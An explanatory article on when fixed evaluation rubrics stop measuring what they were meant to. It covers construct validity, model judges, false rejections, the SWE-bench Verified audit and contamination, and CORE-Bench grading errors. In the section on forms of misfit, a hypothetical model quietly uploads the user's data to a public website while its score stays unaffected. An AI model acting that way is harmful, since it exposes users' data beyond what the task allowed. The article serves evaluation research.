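# Detecting when a fixed evaluation rubric no longer fits the behaviour it scores

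## Rubrics, graders and the qualities they are meant to measure

An evaluation rubric is a fixed standard for scoring work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and projects, and AI researchers now use them to score the text, code and actions that AI models produce. Developers use the scores to compare models, look for safety problems before release and train new models. People usually write a rubric before they see the outputs it will score, so they have to guess what those outputs will look like. The rubric then stays the same as models change quickly. Evaluators need to know what a rubric's scores are meant to measure before they can tell whether it still fits.

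### Forms of rubric and kinds of grader

Suppose a user asks a language model to write a short function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and to give the median of 7, 1, 4 and 10. The median is the middle value of the sorted list. Four numbers have no single middle value, so the median is the average of the middle two, 4 and 7, which is 5.5.

A rubric for this task could consist of written criteria, each scored separately, such as "the function averages the two middle values when the list has an even length" and "a beginner could follow the explanation". It could instead be a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the function on chosen lists and check, for example, that the list 3, 1, 2 returns 2. Or it could be a reference answer, here the number 5.5, which the grader compares with the number the model reported. Unit tests don't measure the quality of the explanation,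 and with only a reference answer, a model that guessed 5.5 would get full marks even if its function were wrong.

The grader is the person, program or language model that applies the rubric. A program can run unit tests or compare an answer with a reference. Written criteria require a person or a model judge, which is a language model that receives the output and the criteria and returns a score. In published research, programs have done most of the grading. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a scoring method. Of these, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, 17.1% used a model judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

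*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three kinds of rubric, from coarse to fine. A holistic rubric gives one overall score, such as 7 out of 10 for the answer about the median. An analytic rubric scores each dimension separately, such as 5 for correctness and 2 for clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no questions. The survey treats the holistic kind as a precursor, and its definition of a rubric requires criteria in ordinary language. Unit tests and reference answers fall outside that definition, but they raise the same problem of fit because they also fix in advance what a good output looks like.

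Until about 2023 evaluators relied heavily on holistic judgements, which, as Chen, Han and colleagues note, revealed little about why a model had succeeded or failed. Explicit criteria help with that and make agreement easier. Two people who disagree about how good the median function is may still agree on whether it averages the two middle values. Cost is another reason to use rubrics. Expert readers are slow and expensive, whereas *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, with list prices between 15 cents and 5 dollars per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text). A fixed rubric also puts models from different years on one scale, which is partly why it tends to stay in use after the models it was written for have gone.

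### What a score stands for

Most people care about the score on the median function only as a sign of whether the model can program. Psychologists use the word "construct" for the quality a score is meant to reflect. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which established the idea, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Coding ability and honesty are constructs in this sense. Nobody can observe them directly, so a grader has to infer them from what a model does.

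Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct, or quality, it is meant to measure, so the same score can support some claims better than others. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, a program checks each short answer for an exact match, and researchers read the total as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation to logical reasoning in general.

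The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what a test's scores mean, not of the test itself. Scores depend on who is responding and in what setting, as well as on the questions. Researchers therefore have to keep checking whether scores keep their meaning from one population to another. Among AI models, the population of test-takers changes every few months. This makes misfit possible, meaning that a rubric's scores no longer track the quality it is meant to measure in the outputs it now scores.

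### Agreement is not validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same output the same score on a second reading and agrees with other reliable graders. Its scores are valid if they measure the quality they are meant to measure. A grader can be perfectly reliable even if its scores have no validity. Suppose a rubric asks which of two essays is better, and every grader picks whichever essay comes first. The graders agree on every pair, but their verdicts contain no information about which essay is better.

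Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this among real model judges. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent judge in their study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers also showed each pair of answers in both orders, so that a judge with no bias would favour each position half the time. With Qwen one of the two positions won about 69% of the comparisons. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels, Qwen agreed with the label 64.5% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because guessing between two answers already gets about half of them right. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount beyond chance that was possible:

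κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Qwen's kappa was 0.289, the third lowest of the 21 judges.

Several graders can share a fault as well. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three model judges with three human annotators on legal analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For comprehensiveness, the agreement coefficient was 0.41 among the judges and only 0.09 among the humans. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the judges were consistent with a pattern common to models and not with human judgement. This may be right, but the humans agreed so little that their average is noisy, and even a good judge would have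 trouble matching it. Either way, the judges' agreement with one another does not guarantee that they were measuring the right thing.

A more direct check is to alter the quality in question and see whether the score moves. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to seven model judges that decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style of a claim. Others changed what it asserted, for instance by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. The judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that called for a different verdict. The second figure depends partly on the method, because Chen, Chen and colleagues compared the judges at settings where each was at least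 90% stable, and a judge that has to be that stable will miss more real changes. Still, a gap this large means that a judge's consistency is weak evidence that it responds to the quality it is meant to measure.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that high consistency among a test's items can even lower its validity, and that it counts in the test's favour only if the theory of the construct implies that the items should correlate. The same applies to a rubric when outputs that pass one criterion also pass the others, which evaluators sometimes take as a good sign. For example, five criteria that all happen to favour long answers will correlate whether or not they measure the intended quality.

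### Two ways for a measure to go wrong

Messick divided the threats to construct validity into two kinds. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. A set of unit tests for the median function has this fault if it contains only lists of odd length, because it never checks the averaging step. Bean and colleagues give a less obvious example. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Success on these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

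The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers a lower mark than their knowledge of history deserves, which Messick calls irrelevant difficulty. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Both also occur in AI evaluation. About a fifth of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues require a structured output format such as JSON, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong can lose marks. Scores can also be too high because of contamination, which means that a model saw the test's questions or answers in training. This is the likely reason that models do markedly worse on newly written questions that resemble GSM8K than on GSM8K itself.

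The grader can add irrelevant variance to scores even when the criteria are sound. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), model judges often conflate separate dimensions such as fluency and relevance. When they do, a relevance score partly reflects how fluent the text is.

Messick thought that both threats operate in every assessment, so the practical question is how large they are. He also admitted that people disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, whether a rubric is wrong to mark down a correct but terse proof depends on whether its writers meant to measure explanation as well as correctness, and often they have not said.

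### What would count as failure

Measurement theorists also disagree about what construct validity is, and each view implies a different kind of evidence that a measure has failed. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts as they apply to language models.

In the oldest of these accounts, Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it with other constructs and with things one can observe, which they called a nomological network. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, its scores should rise with sweating under threat and show little relation to social class. A coding rubric should likewise agree with other tests of coding, and agree less with tests of unrelated abilities. The signs of failure are a missing correlation that the theory predicted, or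 a strong correlation where it predicted none. In either case, the test may be measuring something else, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been poor.

A second account, which Messick proposed and Michael Kane refined, treats validity as a matter of argument. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) asks the evaluator to set out each inference that leads from the responses to the interpretation and use of the score, and then to judge how plausible each one is. For the median task, the argument might run from "the function passed these tests" to "the function works on any list", then to "the model can program", and finally to "a company can let it edit its code". Kane does not count an interpretation as valid if it is poorly defined or rests on doubtful inferences or assumptions, so the last step could fail even if every unit test was correct.

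The third account, from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), is causal. A measure is valid if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. It fails if the attribute doesn't exist or if something else causes the scores to vary. The experiment with edited claims comes close to providing causal evidence, since it changes the attribute and checks whether the verdict changes.

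Freiesleben prefers the network account. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and research into the internal workings of models has so far mainly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours. He also thinks the argument-based account says too little about what the construct is. Borsboom objects to the network account that correlations are not enough, however large. This objection has some force, because two tests can agree by sharing a fault. Somebody deciding whether a rubric still works has little reason to pick only one account, since a lost correlation, an inference that no longer holds and a score that fails to respond to a real change are all grounds for suspicion.

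### How often benchmarks defend their validity

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how much of this evidence exists for published benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened these down to 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

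Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. The standard was not high, since the count includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Fewer made comparisons that could have exposed a problem: 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of its kind, 32.4% with human performance and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

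These percentages rest on the reviewers' judgement, which was only moderately reliable. In a sample of 46 articles that were reviewed twice, the average chance-corrected agreement was 0.524. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. Any evidence an article offered could only concern the models available at the time.

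## What it means for a rubric to stop fitting

A rubric fits if its scores on current outputs track the intended construct closely enough for the way people use those scores. Fit therefore depends on the outputs and the use as well as the rubric, so a rubric can stop fitting even if its wording stays the same.

Suppose the unit tests for the median function compare the printed result with the text "5.5". They work well as long as models print decimals. Then a newer model uses exact fractions, which avoid rounding errors, and its function prints "11/2". The function is correct but fails the tests. A rubric can also stop fitting when people use its scores for a new purpose. Tests that are good enough for ranking models may be too weak for a hospital deciding whether to run a model's code on patient records.

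*Position* (2025) applies measurement theory from the social sciences to generative AI and argues that a new purpose is as good a reason as a new population to examine validity again.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the step from scores to conclusions as a short formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

An inference about a set of models depends on both measurements and assumptions. In the example, the measurement is that the function failed its test, and the inference is that the model can't write a median function. One assumption is that a correct function prints a decimal. Once models print fractions, the measurement is still accurate, but the assumption is false and the inference no longer follows. So nobody can tell from a rubric's wording alone whether it still fits.

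### Three forms of misfit

The rejected fraction is a false rejection, an output that has the intended quality but is scored as if it didn't. A false acceptance is the opposite error. For example, a median function that never averages the two middle values passes tests that contain only lists of odd length.

A rubric can also stop fitting when a model does something that no criterion covers. Suppose a model writes a correct median function, explains it clearly and adds a line that uploads the user's list to a public website. If the criteria cover only correctness and clarity, the upload doesn't affect the score. Whether the score is wrong depends on the construct the rubric is meant to measure. The score may still be a fair measure of programming skill, but it is a false acceptance if a company wants to know whether it can trust the model with its data. A missing criterion can also hide a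 merit, such as warning the user about a likely typing error in the list.

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes university teachers who find, when marking essays and projects, that the quality of a work depends on something missing from the published criteria. Markers are not allowed to count this "emergent" criterion, as Sadler calls it, because publishing the list amounted to a promise that only the listed criteria would matter. They also meet work that is brilliant overall without being outstanding on every criterion, and work that does well on each criterion but is mediocre as a whole. Sadler developed these observations in conversations with academics and did not count how often such cases occur.

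He adds that many teachers quietly adjust the scores on single criteria until the total agrees with their overall judgement. This makes misfit harder to detect, because the rubric appears to fit when the graders aren't actually following it. Model judges may instead follow the rubric too closely. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe a "criteria gap bias", in which listing what a judge should attend to also lets the judge ignore everything else.

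### Other explanations for a change in scores

If the pass rate on a coding rubric falls from 80% to 70% when a new model arrives, misfit is only one possible reason. To check whether misfit caused the drop, evaluators need a stored sample of older outputs with their original scores, and an outside check, such as a programmer who examines the functions without seeing the test results.

The new model may write worse code, in which case the programmer will agree that the rejected functions are faulty. Random grader error is also easy to recognise. It varies when the same grader scores the same output several times, and it partly cancels over many outputs. Errors due to misfit repeat because they depend on something in the output, as when a test that looks for "5.5" rejects "11/2" every time.

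The grader may have changed instead. A company can update a model judge without changing its name, and human evaluators' standards can shift as they grade outputs, which is called criteria drift. If the old outputs in the stored sample now get different scores under the same rubric, by more than random error would explain, the grader has changed.

Finally, the rubric may have been bad from the start rather than stopped fitting, in which case the programmer will find similar errors among the old outputs. For example, Chen and colleagues report that on JudgeBench, a set of items with objectively correct labels, GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a carelessly generated one.

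The rubric has probably stopped fitting if the old outputs keep their scores and the programmer agrees with those scores, but rates the new outputs consistently higher or consistently lower than the rubric does. Real cases can be mixed, as when a small defect does little harm for years and then becomes the main source of reported failures.

### Why improvement alone can end fit

Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of valid outputs and correctly rejects all invalid ones. A model that succeeds half the time produces 5,000 valid outputs in 10,000 attempts. The grader rejects 250 of these, along with all 5,000 invalid outputs, so 250 of the 5,250 reported failures, or about 5%, are wrong rejections. The table shows the same calculation for models that succeed more often.

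| True success rate | Invalid outputs rejected | Valid outputs rejected | Wrong rejections as a share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 4.8% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 400 | 16.7% |
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 48.7% |
| 99% | 100 | 495 | 83.2% |

The rubric, the grader and the error rate are the same in every row. Only the model has improved. In general, let p be the true success rate and d the probability that the grader rejects a valid output. A fraction pd of all outputs is valid but rejected, and a fraction 1 − p is invalid and rejected. The share of wrong rejections among reported failures is therefore

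pd / ((1 − p) + pd)

This share reaches one half when pd = 1 − p, or p = 1/(1 + d). That is a success rate of about 95% when d = 5% and 83% when d = 20%. If the grader also passes some invalid outputs, it counts fewer real failures, and the share is higher.

How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Suppose two models have true success rates of 95% and 99%, and the grader rejects 5% of each model's valid outputs. The first model fails five times as often as the second, but their measured failure rates are 9.75% and 5.95%, so the difference looks much smaller than it is. The order is still right, so the rubric still works for someone who only wants to know which model is better. But someone who studies the better model's failures to learn what it can't do will mostly be looking at correct work. Even the order is safe only if the grader rejects the same share of valid outputs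 from both models. If the better model writes in a less familiar way and the grader rejects 10% of its valid outputs, it scores 89.1% and falls behind the weaker model's 90.25%.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found the predicted pattern in 15 older benchmarks on which models already did well. They gave the questions to leading models of January 2025 and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' failures. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, at least 5% of the questions were faulty, while the best models scored about 95%. One faulty problem, for example, begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. When GSM8K was new, models solved fewer than half of its problems, so the same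 faults could explain only a small part of their failures.

On GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the share of faulty questions was higher than the models' error rate, so the models must have got credit on some faulty questions. Perhaps they guessed what the question's writer meant or had seen the answer in training. This is a reason not to treat d as a constant. It can fall as models learn to match an answer key, or rise as they find solutions that the key's writer never considered.

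Vendrow and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of blaming the benchmark for every remaining failure. After they removed or corrected the faulty questions, models still made errors, and on most of the benchmarks none got every question right. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and the model must say what "it" refers to. Most models chose the pen instead of the coffee.

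Image recognition provides a larger measurement. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to examine the images that models got "wrong". In the whole set, 11.1% of the original labels were incorrect. Among the images that one standard classifier missed, the figure was 28%, and among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers missed, it was 61%. (The two relabellings disagree about 14% of the images, and the other one puts the last figure at 69%.) Guo writes the relationship as

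θ = πc / f

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the images that every model misses, π the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of images that every model misses, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that every model misses. The reported figures give a c of about 21%. For correctly labelled images, the corresponding share is below 2%. An image that defeats every model is thus much more likely than others to have a wrong label. Auditors who look only at tasks that models persistently fail, as those of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified did, should likewise expect more false rejections there than in the benchmark as a whole.

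ImageNet-A is an exception to this effect. It consists of images that a particular type of classifier got wrong. An annotator relabelled a sample of them without seeing any model's answers. Of the original labels the annotator could judge, only 10% were wrong, which is no more than in ImageNet itself. After the screening, people selected clear pictures of single objects, and this may have removed many of the errors.

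Guo also found that wrong verdicts can cancel in the total. ImageNet-Hard is another benchmark of images that a model failed, and about half of it comes from ImageNet. On the images there that show at least one ImageNet class, the best model scored 64.3% with the original answers and 65.3% when only the classes that people had found in the image counted as correct. The score rose by only one percentage point, although the model gained credit for 26% of its supposed errors and lost it for 13% of its supposed successes. The original answers were still usable for ranking, since the ten best models moved by at most two places, but they were a poor guide to which images the model had got wrong.

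### The argument that no finite list is enough

The rubrics discussed so far were once good enough. Sadler gives an informal version of a more radical argument, that no finite list of criteria can fit every task. Published essay rubrics commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he once gathered more than 50 from such rubrics, and the collection was still incomplete. Any rubric short enough to use therefore leaves out some criteria. If graders apply the same rubric to all works, some works will probably have important features it omits, and their grades will be biased.

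Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, present a mathematical version. CARMO is a method in which a language model writes new criteria for each query before it scores the answers, and the theorem is part of the case for it. The full argument has four premises:

1. A rubric has a finite number n of criteria, each of which assigns a number to every output.
2. The total score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant.
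3. Outputs can vary in more ways than the criteria and the constant can describe. If the number of distinct outputs is finite, it must be greater than n + 1.
4. The true quality also assigns a number to every output, and for any such assignment there could be a task on which it is the quality that matters.

The theorem follows from everything except the last premise. For any criteria c₁ to cₙ there is a quality R, which differs between outputs, such that

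min E[(R − (α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β))²] = Var(R)

E is the average over outputs, and the minimum is over all choices of the weights α and the constant β. The left side is therefore the smallest mean squared error any weighting can achieve. Var(R), the variance of the quality, is the error from giving every output the same average score. The best weighting of the criteria therefore predicts this quality no better than ignoring them all. The last premise allows for a task on which R is what matters, which makes this a claim about tasks.

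The proof treats each criterion as a vector in a space with one dimension for every distinct output. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if the average of their product is zero. The criteria and the constant span at most n + 1 dimensions. Since the space has more than that, it contains a nonzero R that is orthogonal to all of them. Orthogonality to the constant means that R averages zero, and it follows that R is uncorrelated with each criterion. Now let S be any weighted sum of the criteria plus a constant. Its error is

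E[(R − S)²] = E[R²] − 2E[RS] + E[S²] = Var(R) + E[S²]

The middle term is zero because S is made up of vectors orthogonal to R. The remaining terms are smallest when S is zero, and the error is then Var(R).

The smallest possible example with yes-or-no criteria has two criteria and four outputs, if no two outputs may have the same scores. Suppose a grader records whether the median function reorders the user's list and whether the explanation warns about reordering. Only the accuracy of the explanation matters.

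| Function reorders the list | Explanation warns of reordering | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | +1 |
| No | Yes | −1 |
| Yes | No | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | +1 |

Let a be the weight for reordering, b the weight for the warning and β the constant. From top to bottom, the outputs score β, β + b, β + a and β + a + b. The two accurate explanations and the two inaccurate ones both average β + (a + b)/2, so no choice of weights can favour accuracy. If the four outputs are equally common, the variance of the quality and the error of the best weighting are both 1.

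### How far the theorem reaches

Gupta and colleagues describe their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria perform badly in complex real settings.

In the example, a grader can measure the quality perfectly with the same two criteria by awarding +1 when the two answers match and −1 when they differ. If x and y are the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is 1 − 2x − 2y + 4xy. The theorem rules out only weighted sums, and this formula also contains a product. The restriction still matters in practice. As Chen and colleagues point out, plain weighted sums treat criteria as independent, although in real rubrics some criteria count only if the output meets others.

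If two outputs have the same score on every criterion, any formula for combining those scores gives them the same total, however much they differ in quality. The median function that uploads the user's data and an otherwise identical one that doesn't are such a pair. Twenty yes-or-no criteria allow about a million combinations of scores, far fewer than the number of programs a model could write, so many programs must share a combination. For estimates of quality based on the scores, the smallest possible mean squared error is the average variance in quality among outputs with identical scores. This error can be large, but if programs with the same scores are about equally good for the purpose at hand, it is negligible and the rubric has enough criteria.

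The theorem also shows only that a badly matched quality exists, not how often evaluators will meet one. Chen and colleagues conclude from it that, as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with true quality approaches zero, however carefully people design it. This does not follow, because the proof contains no probability distribution over tasks.

One could add such a distribution by treating the quality as a random direction in the space of outputs, but the qualities people care about are not random. Users want correct and relevant answers on many tasks, and rubric writers choose criteria with that in mind. If the quality were a random direction, n independent criteria would explain on average n/(m − 1) of its variance, where m is the number of equally common outputs. With 20 criteria and 2,001 outputs that would be 1%, and with millions of outputs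 close to zero.

The theorem also doesn't clearly favour criteria that adapt to each query. If a program uses a fixed procedure to write new criteria for each query and then scores the answer, it still gives each output a single total. The theorem applies to that total as the only criterion, so some quality is uncorrelated with it too. To do better, the program needs information about what the new task requires. Gupta and colleagues state the advantage of adaptive criteria only as an informal conjecture. Their experiments are better evidence, although CARMO improved results by only 2.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score other models' outputs.

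How much a fixed list misses therefore has to be observed, and the answer will differ between uses. For someone who only wants to know whether a medical reference service gives false information, factual accuracy may remain a sufficient criterion for years. Sadler exempts some technical tasks from his own criticism. If students have to design a method for solving a class of problems, effectiveness, efficiency and robustness may fully define quality.

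Some developers have looked for short, general lists of criteria. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) extracts criteria from individual comparisons between two answers, then condenses them into a small core set. *PReMISE* (2026) tested how often the criteria in such lists apply, using UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences between model answers. The Auto-Rubric criteria applied to only 3% of prompts, whereas 11.5 of the 20 criteria in PReMISE's own rubric applied to a typical prompt. This result comes from a paper comparing its own method with a rival, and a criterion can apply to a prompt without measuring anything important. Still, it is evidence that a fixed list can stay relevant across varied requests.

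Rubrics look less promising for expert work. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks on which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the ranking of answers by quality, compared with 0.908 for direct comparison of pairs of answers.

Sadler proposes a demanding test for a list of criteria. Evaluators should try to find or create an outstanding work that does not excel on all the criteria, and a mediocre work that is strong on every one. The list is sufficient to the extent that both attempts fail. Evaluators of AI models would have to repeat the search with outputs from each new generation of models, because a list that passed with older outputs could fail with newer ones.

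## Valid work that is marked as failure

A false rejection looks the same as a real failure in a table of results, so evaluators usually have to recheck rejected work to find false rejections. OpenAI did this on a large scale for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that AI companies widely used to report progress.

### Tests that reject working code

Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or change request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer has already resolved the issue and added unit tests for the new code. The model gets the issue's text and the old code, but not the tests. It passes if its changes satisfy the programmer's tests without breaking other parts of the project. Because the tests were written alongside one particular solution, they may fail a model that solves the issue differently.

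OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow: they required details of the original solution and so rejected other working code. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad because they also checked for features not mentioned in the task. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

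One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes, and a user filed an issue because the diagrams left out type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. Where the code declared `a: str`, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". The programmer who made this change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, even though the name does not appear in the issue. A model's code can produce the right diagram with a differently named helper or none at all, but then the import fails and none of the tests in the file run.

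In one task from sympy, an algebra library, the tests check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. The task concerns a function that solves equations such as xⁿ = a modulo p, where the two sides only need to leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the task description, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The programmer's change fixed this and two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

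Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar fault in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building software. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail because it saved a valid script somewhere else.

### How many tasks are flawed

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the audited tasks for their difficulty, and errors are likely to be more common among difficult tasks. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. This is probably an underestimate, since nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. An overly narrow test would go unnoticed if o3 happened to choose the expected function name.

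If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so less than three percentage points would have been left to gain.

These flaws had survived an earlier screening that was meant to remove them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes that screening, in which 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them found a severe problem. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In one task, the tests required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks and selected the 500 in SWE-bench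 Verified from the rest.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the screened tasks, compared with 16% of the original ones. An easier mix of tasks could explain some of this gain, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed many impossible tasks.

OpenAI expected this procedure to remove too many tasks, yet it left at least 82 that the later reviewers considered seriously flawed. The two groups may have applied different standards. It may also be hard for someone who knows the original solution to imagine all the other ways to write it. Later reviewers have an advantage because they can see those other ways in models' repeated attempts at the task.

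### What it means to pass a nearly impossible test

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the gain in the best score over the previous six months.

One of these tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. This information was in Django's public release notes, and the model had evidently learned it in training.

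To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the task, the original solution and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. One model judged how much each answer revealed, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models had memorised some tasks in detail. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given only a task's ID, reproduced parts of the description and the exact change to the program. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a solution from a short hint.

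A pass on a nearly impossible task is much stronger evidence of contamination than a pass on a fair one. Suppose a model has seen the solutions to 300 of 1,000 tasks whose tests require a name that the task doesn't state. It passes 60% of the tasks it has seen, and 2% of the others by guessing the name. That makes 180 passes from memory and 14 from guessing, so about 93% of its passes come from tasks it has seen. If it had also seen the solutions to 300 of 1,000 fair tasks, it might pass 90% of those and 80% of the others. Only about 33% of its passes would then come from tasks it had seen, which is close to the 30% expected if having seen a task made no difference.

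Narrow tests and contamination therefore make each other worse. A test that requires a name the task doesn't state rejects valid code from a model that has never seen the original solution, but passes code from a model that has memorized it. The ranking then depends partly on what each company's training data included. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

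The audit's individual examples are well supported, because the issues and tests are public and anyone can compare them. The general conclusion about rising scores is less certain, because OpenAI showed that models remember some tasks but did not estimate how much this raises each model's score. A model might also guess a natural name such as `get_annotation` without having seen it.

### CORE-Bench and the answer 96.12

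CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An agent receives a paper's code and data, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Correcting grading errors accounted for less than half of that gain.

The benchmark's developers separate the two causes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They first ran Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in many steps. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the model with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and also found errors in the grading.

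| Scaffold | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected | 95% |

The new scaffold accounts for 36 percentage points of the gain and the corrected grading for 17. This division depends on the order of the changes. Without a corrected score for CORE-Agent, it is unclear how much the grading errors lowered the model's score in the first run. The scaffold's effect also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% with Claude Code, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with it than with CORE-Agent.

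The grading errors involved nine tasks. The developers checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight of them by hand and accepted all eight. They removed the ninth because nobody could complete it: its code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

Some of the eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader accepted only one interpretation. Others involved tiny numerical differences. Anthropic mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader expected 96.124991…, which is the same number before rounding. The likely explanation lies in how the developers had set the range of acceptable answers. They ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. The usual formula is

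x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where x̄ is the average result, s the standard deviation between runs and n the number of runs. With three runs, t is about 4.30, so the interval extends about 5s in each direction. This works well if the results vary a little. But if the code gives exactly the same result every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. With a standard deviation of just 0.002, the interval would have extended about 0.01 each way and included 96.12. The most reproducible papers thus had the least forgiving grading.

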